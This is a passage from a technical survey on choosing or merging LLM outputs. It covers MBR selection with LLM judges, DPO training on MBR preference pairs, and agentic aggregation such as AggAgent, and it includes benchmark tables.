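With 32 candidates, estimating the English–German table from a sixteenth of its scores lowered COMET from 83.5 to 82.9, while using an eighth preserved almost all of the quality. At that fraction, a pool of 30 would need more than 100 judgements, and the table for a pool of five is too small for estimation to be worthwhile. The evidence for both pruning and table estimation comes only from translation metrics, and an LLM judge's coarser, noisier scores could make either less accurate.

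The method of Tomov and colleagues combines answers as numbers or other structures, and often needs no table. For example, the average of the samples minimizes the expected squared error.

### Training on selected answers

A developer can also do the selection once, during training. Wu and colleagues first trained the base versions of Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-13b to follow instructions on 3,000 examples. Each model then generated 12 answers to each of 3,000 new prompts, and Prometheus scored them by MBR. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair.

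The models learned from these pairs by Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log\operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ a fixed copy from before that round. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the copy. Wu and colleagues did three rounds, each with new prompts and answers from the latest model.

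| Model and decoding | AlpacaEval 2.0, 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, greedy | 5.2 | 8.2 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Before training, MBR with 30 candidates | 10.0 | 13.6 | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| Trained on best-of-N pairs, greedy | 6.4 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| Trained on MBR pairs, greedy | 8.9 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |

The 13B model trained on MBR pairs did better with greedy decoding than the original model did with MBR on both benchmarks. The 7B model did so only on MT-Bench. The rejected answers were important. When the 7B model learned only to imitate the MBR winners, it reached just 6.5% on AlpacaEval after three rounds.

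The three rounds required about 1.2 million judgements, as many as MBR with 30 candidates would use on about 1,400 user prompts. A busy service could save that many judgements quickly, though the training itself also takes compute.

Training can make the selector's biases permanent. An operator can replace a judge that favours long answers, but a model trained on its choices will keep writing them. The trained models wrote longer answers than the originals, which could have helped them on MT-Bench, where the scores have no length correction. A preference for a certain style could also carry over.

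Training on MBR pairs can also reinforce a mistake that most samples share. The rejected answer may then be the only correct one, and DPO would make the mistake more common in the next round's samples. Having people or a different kind of judge check some of the pairs before each round would help catch such errors.

### Merging candidates into a new answer

A model can also combine the candidates instead of choosing one. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D’souza and colleagues (2025) argue that selection wastes useful material in the rejected answers. They propose that an LLM judge write a new answer from the best parts of all the candidates. Merging takes one call, like one-prompt selection, but the model has to write a full answer.

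Li and colleagues compared the options at a fixed budget of four calls. With GPT-4o mini, merging three answers won 55.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, while choosing one of the three won 50.2% and greedy decoding 48.0%. On the MATH benchmark, merging three answers scored 78.3% and a majority vote over four 77.3%. At least one of the sampled answers was correct on 86.7% of those problems, so merging still missed many correct solutions.

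Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tested merging on agents that search the web and write answers or reports. They ran each agent eight times per question. Their method, AggAgent, gives the merging model tools to search the records of those runs and read only the relevant parts. The table shows average scores over six benchmarks and the extra cost relative to the eight runs.

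| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 30.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 | – |
| Answer with the highest stated confidence | 39.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 | none |
| Merging the final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 | 3.7% |
| Merging summaries of the runs | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 41% |
| AggAgent | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 | 5.7% |

Merging helped most with long answers. On difficult medical questions, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 21.8 by merging final answers and 8.8 by choosing the most confident one. On short-answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing scored higher, with 58.1 compared to 54.2 for merging. The selector relied on the agents' stated confidence, so these results don't show that merging beats a good judge.

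Eight runs of the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash, merged by AggAgent, beat a single run of the 229-billion-parameter MiniMax-M2.5 on average. The larger model scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, by 45.7 to 37.4, and on questions that required a complete list of answers. When MiniMax-M2.5 merged the smaller model's runs, it solved more problems on one search benchmark than the eight runs had solved between them, which a method that only selects one of the runs could not do.

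*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) argues for selecting one candidate rather than merging several. It cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues, in which merged answers were often copies of one input. Selection is also easier to train, because a developer can check every candidate once and reuse the results, whereas each newly merged answer needs another check.
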